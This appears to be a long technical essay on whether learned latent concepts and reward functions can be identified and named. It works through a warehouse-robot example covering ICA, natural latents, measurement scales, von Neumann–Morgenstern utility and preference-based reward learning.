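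The same thing can happen in the warehouse. Suppose the robot earns a bonus only if it has met its quota and the supervisor approves. A network predicts the bonus from two internal concepts labeled "quota met" and "approved", but the first tracks approval and the second tracks the quota. The bonus rule treats both conditions alike, so the swap never changes a prediction. If the robot has met its quota and the supervisor disapproves, the network correctly predicts no bonus, but its labels wrongly indicate that the robot missed its quota. Both concepts can still satisfy D1 and D2, because only their labels are wrong.

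Researchers call such cases reasoning shortcuts. Barbiero and colleagues point out that when the data and the model allow several assignments of meanings, choosing the right one requires more information. A probe can match the model's concepts with human ones and show that two labels need swapping.

According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), this repair, matching concepts with names after training, works only if the model has recovered the concepts up to reordering and component-wise invertible transformations. A conversion table can fix a network that adds handwritten digits if the network has only shuffled them, for instance by reporting 8 for every 4, but no table can separate two different digits that the network reports as 6. This requirement is weaker than D2 and suits categories better, since any consistent shuffle of ten digits fits in a table with ten rows. It is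 still hard to satisfy. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, 2025) derives conditions for identifying both the concepts and the part of the model that reasons with them, and reports that existing methods often fail to meet those conditions, even when combined with several remedies.

### Quine's rabbit

One correctly labelled image of a robot that has met its quota under a disapproving supervisor is enough to expose the swap in the bonus network. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that some ambiguities remain even after all such evidence is collected. In his best-known example, which Rane and colleagues retell, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part", or "rabbit stage", a short slice of a rabbit's existence.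 Quine held that infinitely many translations fit everything the linguist could observe of the speaker's behaviour, and concluded that translation, meaning and reference are indeterminate.

In identifiability terms, these translations of "gavagai" form an equivalence class, and "gavagai means rabbit" is not invariant across the class. More pointing cannot help, because any scene with a rabbit also contains a rabbit stage and undetached rabbit parts. The classifier's "wolf" is easier to settle, since a picture of a wolf on grass separates wolves from snow. Approval can likewise be separated from a pleased expression, because a supervisor can smile politely at work she is about to reject.

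Rane and colleagues conclude that an AI system's fluent use of a word does not establish that it has the same concept we do. They want evidence of a shared conceptual structure behind the words. People seem to share enough of this structure to talk about apples, even though one person may think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) begin *Natural Latents* with Quine's problem that models that make the same predictions can have very different internal structures. They also note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must do most of the work of finding candidate meanings before they hear the word. They look for variables that any two agents could translate, whatever other concepts each agent uses.

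Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a model of the same environment, and they agree on how to divide some of what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The theorem involves three conditions:

- Agreement: both models give the same distribution for (X₁, X₂).
- Mediation: each agent's latents Λ explain everything the two parts have in common, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone determines Alice's latent, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

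A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from any large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk don't help us predict those of a distant one.

Suppose one camera in the warehouse shows the charge lamp and the boxes, and a second shows the supervisor's face and the boxes. Either image reveals the number of deliveries D. If the causal graph is B → D → A, then once we know D, the battery B carries no further information about approval A. If the cameras' noise is also independent, the first image then carries no further information about the second, so D is a natural latent.

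The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, any latents of Bob's that satisfy mediation must determine it. Given the values of Bob's latents, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two quantities are always equal, under Bob's model as well as Alice's, because the models agree on the observations. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so Alice's latent has a single value for each setting of Bob's latents.

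No weaker condition gives the same guarantee. Bob could use the whole image X₁ as his latent, because X₁ no longer varies once it is fixed and so cannot correlate with X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ alone as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The guarantee covers Bob's latents as a set. He might use u and v, the 45-degree rotation of D and A, which together determine D although neither is D. If Bob's latent is natural too, then each agent's latent determines the other's, but the translation can be any one-to-one recoding. Bob's variable could be −D, D³ or a shuffled list of counts, so the theorem doesn't fix its direction or scale. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but someone still has to find it and establish that people call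 this variable "parcels delivered".

### Objections to the three conditions

The redundancy condition excludes much of what people want to name. The first camera in the example does not show the supervisor's face, so approval is not a natural latent and the theorem guarantees nothing about it. A commenter on the forum post *Natural Latents* raises the general problem that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining.

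Mediation creates the opposite problem, because the latent has to include everything the two parts share. If passing clouds darken both images, D no longer explains all the dependence between them. The natural latent becomes the pair of D and the lighting, and that pair has no everyday name. If Bob's latents leave out the lighting, they do not satisfy mediation, so the theorem does not apply to them.

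The two conditions are also hard to satisfy together. A forum post from June 2026, *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share*, connects them to older measures from information theory. Wyner's common information is the minimum complexity of a latent that satisfies mediation, and Gács and Körner's is the most information that a redundant latent can carry. For most distributions the two measures differ, and no exact natural latent exists. If two Gaussian variables have a correlation of 0.6, for example, the only function of one that always equals a function of the other is a constant, which cannot explain the correlation. A follow-up post, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, adds that one percent noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the interesting cases are usually approximate, and their theorem allows for small errors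 in mediation and redundancy.

Two agents whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which X₁ and X₂ are the input and output of a channel that carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, so her natural latent is the whole million-bit message. Bob is almost certain that the output is unrelated to the input, so his natural latent is empty. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. Their latents differ by a million bits, although their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure. This means that 50 bits of evidence could bring either of them round to the other's view.

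Some commenters doubted that this is a defect, because a short paper with a decisive experiment can also overturn a researcher's concepts. They also questioned whether a person and an AI system with broadly similar experience would ever disagree in this way. The post partly addresses the problem with a specific way of constructing natural latents that limits the mismatch between two agents, but the limit loosens as the number of observed variables grows.

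## Unknown order, sign and component-wise scale

Natural latents exist only when separate parts of the data each determine the same variable. Most identifiability theorems instead make assumptions about how the latents vary or mix. Many of the strongest show that a method recovers every latent separately, but in an unknown order and on an unknown scale. The oldest of these theorems concerns linear mixtures.

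### Linear mixtures

Suppose the latents z are independent and the mixing function is linear, so that x = Wz for an unknown invertible matrix W. Comon showed in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994) that W is then unique up to the order and scale of its columns, provided at most one latent is Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s.

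Theis (2004), in *Uniqueness of real and complex linear independent component analysis revisited*, gives a simpler proof, and two latents are enough to see its main idea. Rescale D and A so that each has variance 1, and look for another pair of independent latents with variance 1. Since both pairs are uncorrelated, the only linear maps between them are rotations, perhaps combined with a sign flip. Write c and s for the cosine and sine of the angle:

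u = cD + sA, v = −sD + cA.

Assume that the densities are smooth and positive. If u and v are independent, their joint log-density is a function of u plus a function of v, so its mixed derivative ∂²/∂u∂v is zero. The same log-density also equals log p_D(D) + log p_A(A), where D = cu − sv and A = su + cv. Differentiating this gives

cs [(log p_A)″(A) − (log p_D)″(D)] = 0.

If cs = 0, the rotation is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the latents or flips their signs. Otherwise the two second derivatives are equal for all values of D and A. One depends only on A and the other only on D, so both must be constant. Both log-densities are therefore quadratic, so D and A are both Gaussian.

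The variance of 1 was only a convention, so the true scale of D remains unknown.

Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) prove in *Beyond independent component analysis* that pairwise mean independence is enough for the theorem to hold if the latents are sufficiently general. Under this condition, knowing one latent may change the spread of another but not its expected value. For example, deliveries and approval might both vary more on busy days. If the condition fails for even one pair, the higher cumulants (statistics such as skewness) generally no longer determine the mixing.

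The robot's causal graph B → D → A violates even this weaker condition, because a higher charge raises the expected number of deliveries. If D = 2B + ν₂ and the disturbances are independent and non-Gaussian, linear ICA recovers the disturbances. One recovered coordinate is then ν₂ = D − 2B, the deliveries beyond what the charge predicts. If an analyst labels this coordinate "deliveries", reordering or rescaling the coordinates will not correct the mistake.

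### Nonlinear mixtures with an auxiliary variable

When the mixing function is nonlinear, independence alone no longer determines the latents. Khemakhem and colleagues add an auxiliary variable t, which the analyst observes along with each image. Suppose t is the work shift. Within each shift the latents are independent, and each follows an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian, gamma and beta distributions. In the simplest case its density is

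p(zᵢ | t) = Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp[Tᵢ(zᵢ) λᵢ(t)] / Zᵢ(t).

The sufficient statistic Tᵢ is a function of the latent that is the same in every shift, and λᵢ(t) is a number that varies between shifts. Qᵢ is another fixed function, and Zᵢ(t) makes the density integrate to 1. For example, if D is measured from its average and is Gaussian with a variance σ² that depends on the shift, then T(D) = D² and λ = −1/(2σ²). If the mean of D also changes between shifts, D has two statistics, D and D², each with its own λ.

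The theorem has three main conditions:

- The mixing function is injective, and any noise is additive and well-behaved.
- The sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and no statistic of a latent is a linear combination of its others.
- With n latents and k statistics for each, there are nk + 1 values of t at which the λ's differ in linearly independent ways.

Three latents with one statistic each therefore need at least four shifts, and three latents with two statistics each need at least seven. But if λ for deliveries and λ for approval always change by the same amount, the third condition fails however many shifts there are.

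Under these conditions, if two models give the same distribution of images in every shift, their sufficient statistics are related by

T(z) = M T̂(ẑ) + c,

where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. This is the theorem's weaker, linear conclusion. Each true statistic may still be a mixture of all the recovered ones.

### How the proof works

The proof compares how likely the same image is in different shifts. Without noise, the log-density of an image x is

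log p(x | t) = V(x) + Σᵢ [log Qᵢ(zᵢ) + Tᵢ(zᵢ) λᵢ(t) − log Zᵢ(t)],

where z = f⁻¹(x) and V(x) measures how much f stretches volumes near x. V is the most complicated term because it depends on the unknown mixing function, but it is the same in every shift. Subtracting the equation for a reference shift 0 therefore removes both V and Q:

log p(x | t) − log p(x | 0) = Σᵢ Tᵢ(zᵢ) [λᵢ(t) − λᵢ(0)] + a constant for each t.

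A second model that fits the images gives the same left-hand side, with its own statistics, λ's and latents on the right. Four shifts yield three such equations. Because the λ's differ in linearly independent ways, these equations have a unique solution for the three true statistics, T(z) = M T̂(ẑ) + c.

Khemakhem and colleagues then remove the mixing in two cases, given some smoothness. In one, each latent has at least two statistics. In the other, each has a single statistic that is not monotonic, such as D². To see how the second case works, suppose that the latents in both models are Gaussian with mean 0 and that only their variances change. Then

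D² = m₁ẑ₁² + m₂ẑ₂² + m₃ẑ₃² + c.

No weight can be negative, because a large value of its coordinate would then make D² negative. The left side reaches its minimum wherever D = 0, which is a two-dimensional surface in the space of latents. The right side reaches its minimum only where every coordinate with a positive weight is zero. Two positive weights would fix two coordinates and leave only a line. So exactly one weight is positive, and D depends only on that recovered coordinate. This is the stronger conclusion, recovery up to a permutation and component-wise functions.

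The latents can remain mixed if they are Gaussian and only their means change. The statistic is then D itself, which is monotonic. Rotating the latents and their means together keeps the latents independent and Gaussian within each shift and leaves the images unchanged.

Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, point out that this linear ambiguity may not affect a classifier trained on the latents, because the class boundaries rotate with the coordinates, but that it would invalidate a causal analysis that tests the latents for independence. They also extend the stronger conclusion to latents that depend on one another within a shift, as long as the dependence comes from a factor that is the same in every shift and therefore, like Q, cancels in the subtraction.

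In a simulation with five latents and 40 time segments, Khemakhem and colleagues' method recovered latents whose average correlation with the true ones was above 0.95, while three other autoencoders did poorly. The data were simulated to satisfy the theorem's conditions, so this is evidence that the training works, but not that real data meet those conditions. The researchers later withdrew a claim that the theorem covers discrete observations, such as yes-or-no answers, after finding an error in the proof.

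### Why the component-wise function remains

Even after the latents are unmixed, each may have passed through its own unknown function. Suppose one analyst uses D as a latent and another uses D³. The second analyst's mixing function takes the cube root and then applies f, so both models produce the same images. If D is independent of the other latents within each shift, so is D³. D³ also follows an exponential family with the same λ's, because suitable changes to T and Q account for the cubing. Since f, T and Q are all unknown, the analysts cannot determine from the images which of them has the true latent.

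In the Gaussian example, the equation reduces to D² = mẑ², so the recovered coordinate is D times a positive or negative constant. This is stronger than the general result, but only because both models had to have Gaussian latents. If the true latent is the cube of a Gaussian variable, a Gaussian model will recover the uncubed variable and still fit every image perfectly.

If a latent ranges over an interval and the unknown invertible function h applied to it is continuous, then h is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing, so it either preserves the order of the latent's values or reverses it. If h were neither, there would be three points a < b < c with h(b) above both h(a) and h(c), or below both. If h(b) is above both, h takes every value just below h(b) at least twice, once between a and b and once between b and c, so it is not invertible. The same argument works with the inequalities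 reversed if h(b) is below both.

The component-wise class includes an unknown sign for each latent. Three latents have 3! × 2³ = 48 combinations of order and direction, and each combination allows infinitely many increasing functions. Coordinates recovered up to these ambiguities also satisfy Marconato and colleagues' two conditions for alignment, which are disentanglement and monotonicity.

The argument fails if the latent's range has a gap. For example, if the battery is always either below 20 percent or above 80, h could reverse the low values and leave the high ones unchanged. Some methods do not recover the latents even up to an invertible function. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the simplest models based on changing distributions may recover only the squares of the latents, in which case two deliveries above average give the same value as two below.

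### What a component-wise change preserves

In the table, one analyst recovers D and A, and another recovers h(D) and k(A), where h and k are continuous and invertible.

| Property | Preserved? | Proof or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Level sets: which images share a value of D | Yes | h(D₁) = h(D₂) exactly when D₁ = D₂ |
| Which of three images has the middle value | Yes | h either keeps the order or reverses it |
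| Independence, including independence given B | Yes | Knowing h(D) is the same as knowing D |
| Mutual information | Yes | It is the average of log[p(D, A) / (p(D) p(A))], and the stretching factors cancel |
| Quantiles | Up to reversal | The 90th percentile of D becomes the 90th of h(D), or the 10th if h is decreasing |
| Mean | No | If D is 1 or 3 with equal chances, its mean is 2, but D³ has mean 14, the cube of 2.41 |
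| Zero correlation | No | See the example below |
| Relative distances | No | Three parcels are closer to five than to zero, but 27 is closer to 0 than to 125 |
| Equal steps | No | Parcel counts of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 8 and 27, with steps of 7 and 19 |

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. If D and A are jointly Gaussian with correlation 0.6, it is about 0.32 bits, and every analyst in the class computes the same number. The entropy of a single continuous latent, however, depends on its scale and rises by one bit when an analyst doubles the latent.

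A component-wise change of scale preserves zero correlation if the latents are independent, but it may not if they are dependent. Suppose the robot delivers D = 1, 2 or 3 parcels equally often, and the supervisor approves (A = 1) only when D = 2, because three parcels block the loading dock. The covariance of D and A is 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0. With D³ in place of D, it is 8/3 − 12 × 1/3 = −4/3. The first analyst would report no linear relationship, while the second would report that approval tends to fall as deliveries rise.

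### Assumptions that fix the scale

Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, assume structural sparsity instead of using an auxiliary variable. Structural sparsity means that for every latent there is a set of measurements that have only that latent in common. For example, suppose one measurement depends on B and D, another on B and A, and a third on D and A. Then the first and second share only B, the first and third share only D, and the second and third share only A. Among the models that fit, the analyst chooses one with the fewest connections between latents and measurements. Mixing the latents would add connections, so under further technical conditions this choice recovers the latents up to order and component-wise functions.

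To reduce these functions to linear ones, Zheng and colleagues also assume that the latents are independent Gaussians and that the mixing function preserves volume. In fact, either assumption is enough if it holds for both the true model and the analyst's. An increasing map from one Gaussian to another must send each percentile to the same percentile, which makes it linear, and the same argument works in reverse for a decreasing map. If instead both mixing functions preserve volume, then so does the map between their latents, and

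|h₁′(z₁)| × |h₂′(z₂)| × |h₃′(z₃)| = 1

everywhere. Changing z₁ alone does not affect the other two factors, so |h₁′| must be constant. The same is true of the others.

Sparsity therefore separates the latents, and the extra assumptions supply their scales. I would be reluctant to rely on either of these for the robot. Suppose a few days have far more deliveries than the rest, and the logarithm of D, rather than D itself, is Gaussian. A model with Gaussian latents will recover log D up to a linear change. An analyst who reads this coordinate as a number of parcels will think an increase from 10 to 20 parcels is the same size as one from 100 to 200.

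### Discrete latents

*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Gu, 2026) assumes that each latent takes only a few values. In the simplest version every latent is 0 or 1, so the robot is charged or not, has met its quota or not, and has its supervisor's approval or not. These three latents have eight possible joint states. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to relabel them, and an unrestricted mixing function can compensate for any relabeling so that the observed data stay the same.

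Two assumptions remove most of these relabellings. One is that the measurements affected by one latent never include all those affected by another. Zhang and colleagues show that this leaves only reorderings of the latents and swaps of 0 and 1, which give 3! × 2³ = 48 relabellings. The other is monotonicity: a measurement's predictor must be higher when all the latents that affect it are 1 than when any of them is 0. This rules out the swaps and leaves the six orderings. The theorem also requires at least seven measurements for three binary latents, and it can fail on a set of parameter values of measure zero. It does not require interventions or an auxiliary variable.

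Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes discrete latents easier to interpret. A reading of 0.7 on a continuous coordinate has no fixed meaning, since an equivalent model might assign 0.2 to the same image, and any cut-off is therefore arbitrary. A discrete latent can directly represent what a doctor or teacher may want to know, such as whether a patient has a disease or a student has mastered a skill. Zhang and colleagues report that the latents they recovered from educational tests and synthetic images closely matched known concepts.

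Their argument relies partly on the fact that the only increasing map from the whole numbers 0 to 10 onto themselves leaves every number unchanged, while an interval has infinitely many increasing maps onto itself. So if D takes every whole value from 0 to 10, and the analyst knows that there are eleven levels, recovering the order of the levels also recovers the parcel count. Zhang and colleagues extend their theorem to latents with several ordered levels, under a similar monotonicity assumption. Latents with different numbers of levels cannot be swapped, which can help the analyst tell them apart.

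The direction of the recovered variable comes from the monotonicity assumption, which camera measurements may not satisfy. In a school test, correct answers count as 1, so 1 naturally means that the student has mastered the skill. When a camera records a supervisor's face, approval raises the smile measurement and lowers the frown measurement, so the analyst has to reverse one of them before the theorem applies. The value 1 then means approval if she reverses the frowns and disapproval if she reverses the smiles.

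Ordered levels that are not counts also give only ranks. The step from 3 to 4 on an approval scale need not represent the same change as the step from 8 to 9. If the values have no order, as with the robot's three parking bays, monotonicity does not apply, and all six ways of labelling the bays may remain possible.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem assumes the true latents are discrete. Battery charge is continuous, so a model with only "charged" and "not charged" has to impose a cut-off that the real battery doesn't have, and the theorem does not justify that choice.

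### How much of a name this supports

Suppose a theorem guarantees that an analyst has recovered B, D and A up to order and continuous component-wise functions. If its assumptions hold, each coordinate responds to one of these latents and nothing else, and covers that latent's whole range. This establishes two of the five claims in a name such as "supervisor approval". The analyst still does not know which coordinate is approval, whether a higher reading means more of it, or how much a given increase represents. The theorem also does not establish whether A is what other people mean by "approval".

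If someone tells her which coordinate is A and whether it rises or falls as A increases, she can use it to rank images by approval. She also needs the scale to report a number of parcels, unless she can recover the count from the order of discrete levels.

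## Order without magnitude: what a rescaled goal variable still says

Suppose someone tells the analyst which of her coordinates tracks deliveries, and that it rises as the robot delivers more. Her coordinate is then c = h(D), where h is an unknown strictly increasing function, such as the cube or the square root. She also sees the robot act in ways that raise c, which makes c a goal variable. She can draw only those conclusions about the robot's goal that hold for every possible h.

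### Scales of measurement

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to measure sensations. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether this was possible, and its members could not agree on what "measurement" meant. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how we can change the numbers without losing information.

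| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | Statement that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Parking bays numbered 1 to 3 | Two robots are in the same bay |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Topaz is harder than quartz |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | Temperature in Celsius | It warmed twice as much today as yesterday |
| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | Weight | One parcel is twice as heavy as another |
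| Absolute | None | A count | The robot delivered six parcels |

Stevens first treated counting as a ratio scale. He later put scales with a natural unit in a separate class, absolute scales, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains. The number of parcels is on an absolute scale, but the analyst's coordinate c is only ordinal. She is like a geologist who can rank minerals by hardness but has no unit for it.

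Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, call the search for a scale's type the uniqueness problem of measurement. This problem closely resembles the search for a model's indeterminacy transformations. Measurement theorists also have a version of an invariant conclusion. Roberts, quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, calls a statement meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every permitted change to the scales it mentions.

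On an ordinal scale, "The robot delivered more on Monday than on Tuesday" is meaningful even if it is false. "It delivered twice as many" is not meaningful, because cubing readings of 4 and 2 gives 64 and 8, which preserves their order but changes their ratio from 2 to 8.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply this. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, nobody should average ordinal data, but he conceded that doing so was often fruitful. According to *Measured Inference*, Marcus-Roberts and Roberts later took a middle position, that researchers may calculate any statistic, but only meaningful hypotheses are of scientific interest. On this view, the analyst may average c over a week, but she should not infer from a higher average that the robot delivered more parcels on average.

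### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Economists similarly distinguish two kinds of utility. A utility function assigns a number to each option so that an agent's preferred options get higher numbers. If there are finitely many options, such a function exists exactly when the agent can compare any two of them and its preferences are transitive. Any increasing function of these numbers represents the same preferences, so this kind of utility is ordinal.

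Lotteries can supply the missing magnitudes, by a method that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Set the utility of zero parcels at 0 and that of nine parcels at 1. Offer the robot a choice between four parcels for certain and a lottery that gives nine parcels with probability p and none otherwise. Then adjust p until the robot is indifferent. The expected utility of the lottery is

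p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p,

so p is also the utility of four parcels. A robot that values every parcel equally is indifferent at p = 4/9. A robot that values the square root of the number of parcels is indifferent at p = √4/√9 = 2/3.

This method assumes that the robot ranks lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit this description exactly when they are complete and transitive and satisfy two further axioms:

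- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when we mix each of them with the same chance of a third outcome.

The utility function is then unique up to a positive affine map, u′ = au + b with a > 0, which puts it on an interval scale. For zero, four and nine parcels, the utilities 0, 4/9 and 1 could equally be 0, 4 and 9, or 1, 5 and 10, but not 0, 2 and 3, even though these numbers are in the same order.

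People often violate independence. In a variant of Maurice Allais's 1953 example, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 66 percent chance of $2,400 removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice in both pairs. Someone with these preferences has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function to recover.

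### Certainty, risk and two goals

If the robot cares only about D and knows the outcome of every action, the analyst can predict its choices without knowing the scale. Suppose one route delivers four parcels and another delivers nine. Since h(9) is greater than h(4) for every increasing h, the robot will take the second route. The analyst can rank any number of routes in the same way.

Now suppose the robot must choose between four parcels for certain and an even chance of zero or nine. The gamble delivers 4.5 parcels on average, so a robot that maximizes the expected value of D will take it. The expected value of √D is 2 for the certain option and (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 for the gamble. An analyst who has recovered √D and assumes that the robot maximizes the expected value of √D will wrongly predict that it refuses the gamble.

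The scale can affect whether a variable counts as a goal. A robot that keeps taking this gamble raises its average deliveries, D, from 4 to 4.5 but lowers its average √D from 2 to 1.5. If we define a goal variable as one that the robot's choices raise on average, D qualifies here and √D does not. If we define it as one that the robot raises whenever it knows the outcomes of its actions, either both qualify or neither does.

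The analyst can still compare some gambles without knowing h. An even chance of four or nine parcels is better than an even chance of zero or nine, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given number. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance, and every increasing h preserves it. If neither gamble dominates the other, which is better depends on h. For example, a certain four parcels is more likely to reach four than an even chance of zero or nine, but less likely to reach nine. An h that jumps sharply just below four therefore favours the certain four, while one that jumps sharply just below nine favours the gamble.

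A similar problem arises without risk if the robot has two goals. Suppose it maximizes D + A and has two options, (D = 4, A = 1) and (D = 1, A = 3). The first wins by 5 to 4. If we replace D with its square root, the first option scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the second scores 1 + 3 = 4, so the second wins, even though the order of the D values hasn't changed. An analyst who doesn't know h can predict the robot's choice only when one option is at least as good on both goals and better on one. When each option is better on one goal, a steep enough h makes the robot choose the one with more deliveries, and a flat enough h makes it choose the one with more approval.

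However, if she can watch the robot make many such trade-offs, they can reveal how much it values each step. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that, under certain conditions, the order of two attributes' joint effects is enough to measure both attributes on additive scales. This is additive conjoint measurement. For example, suppose the robot's total utility is v(D) + w(A), for unknown functions v and w. It is indifferent between (D = 3, A = 1) and (D = 1, A = 2), and also between (D = 6, A = 1) and (D = 3, A = 2). Then

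v(3) − v(1) = w(2) − w(1) = v(6) − v(3).

The robot values going from one parcel to three as much as going from three to six, because each compensates for the same loss of approval. The analyst can discover this equality without lotteries. But if her coordinate is D³, she learns only that the robot values the change from 1 to 27 as much as the change from 27 to 216, not that these readings stand for one, three and six parcels.

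The same limitation applies to thresholds. If the robot stops working once it has delivered six parcels, an analyst with D³ will see it stop at 216. She can tell which images show a robot that has reached its quota, but not what the quota is.

### Pursuit and avoidance

If the analyst doesn't know her coordinate's direction either, it may be D³ or −D³, and a robot that raises it may be pursuing deliveries or avoiding them. The best outcome under one interpretation is the worst under the other, so she can't tell whether the robot does what its owner wants. She can still conclude that the number of deliveries matters to the robot.

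Even an analyst who knows the direction of her coordinate can face this problem if she doesn't know how the robot's behaviour relates to its reward. An agent that always chooses the highest value of R makes the same choices as one that always chooses the lowest value of −R. Reward-learning methods usually avoid this by assuming that the agent at least roughly maximizes its reward.

Learning how behaviour depends on reward from the same data used to infer the reward is difficult. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann. If an algorithm learns the reward and the model of behaviour together from one stream of data, and prefers simple combinations of the two, some unsatisfactory solutions will always remain available to it. Few engineers would deliberately build a robot to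 minimize its reward, but we cannot learn this from the robot's choices.

### What comparisons reveal about a reward function

Researchers can also learn about a reward function by asking people to compare an AI system's behaviours. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a person can reliably judge which of two responses is better, even though they can't give a paragraph of text a meaningful numerical score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the predominant method for aligning large language models, turns such comparisons into a numerical reward function and trains a system to maximize it.

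Skalse and colleagues work out how much of a reward function unlimited comparisons would determine. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and each transition from a state s to a state s′ through an action a has a reward R(s, a, s′). The return G of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A fragment is any finite piece of a trajectory.

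| Theorem | Data | What remains unknown about R |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |
| 3.9 | Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping, and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| 3.10 | Noiseless ranking of fragments | At least the unit, and at most any increasing change that keeps zero at zero, besides the rewards of impossible transitions |
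| 3.11 | Noiseless ranking of complete trajectories | At least the unit, shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions |
| 3.12 | Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | Exactly the unit, shaping and the rewards of unreachable transitions |

Shaping moves reward from one part of a trajectory to another. It replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ assigns a number to each state, with the same number k for every starting state. When we add up the discounted rewards along a complete trajectory, all the Φ terms cancel except the initial one. Every return therefore falls by k, and the differences between returns stay the same.

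For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot receives a reward of 2 for each delivery. Let Φ be 1 while it carries a parcel and 0 otherwise. The new reward function gives it 0.9 for picking up a parcel, −0.1 for each further step with the parcel, and 1 for delivering it. If it picks up a parcel and delivers it on the next step, its return is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 under the old rewards and 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 under the new ones. Someone who compares only complete trajectories therefore cannot tell whether the reward is entirely for delivering parcels or partly for picking them up.

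How much a noiseless ranking reveals depends on the environment. Suppose the robot can only deliver a small parcel, for a reward of 1, or a large one, for 1.9. With γ = 0.9, delivering two small parcels in a row gives a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as delivering one large parcel. A perfect judge will report a tie, which holds only if the larger reward is 1.9 times the smaller, so the ranking determines the rewards except for their unit. As with the two goals, the scale comes from a trade-off, here between the size of a reward and its delay.

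In another environment, the robot might receive a reward on its first step and nothing afterwards. A perfect judge's ranking would show only that the reward is positive, because any positive reward would produce the same ranking.

For lotteries, Skalse and colleagues apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to returns. If a judge's preferences between lotteries follow the expected return, those preferences determine G up to a positive affine map. Multiplying G by a constant changes the unit of the reward, and adding a constant to G corresponds to shaping.

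### Why noise can help

Noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones in these theorems, because a judge who makes mistakes makes fewer of them when the difference is large. Skalse and colleagues assume Boltzmann noise, in which the probability of choosing the second of two trajectories is

p = exp(βG₂) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)].

The number β measures the judge's reliability. Solving for the difference in returns gives

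G₂ − G₁ = (1/β) log[p/(1 − p)].

If β = 1, a judge chooses the better trajectory 73 percent of the time when the returns differ by 1, and 88 percent of the time when they differ by 2. A perfect judge would choose it every time in both cases, so the choices would not reveal how much the returns differ. The proof of Theorem 3.8 compares a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero, so the formula gives the transition's reward directly. If β is unknown, the comparisons determine only β times the reward, which again leaves the reward's scale undetermined.

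Skalse and colleagues warn that the result relies heavily on unlimited data and on the precise form of the noise. If a judge makes a mistake 10 percent of the time however much better one option is, the better option is chosen 90 percent of the time in every comparison, and only the order can be recovered. Even when larger differences do lead to fewer mistakes, their estimated sizes depend on the assumed form of the noise. If a judge prefers the better option 73 percent of the time in one comparison and 99.9 percent in another, the second difference is 6.9 times the first under Boltzmann noise, but 5.0 times under Gaussian noise, another common assumption.

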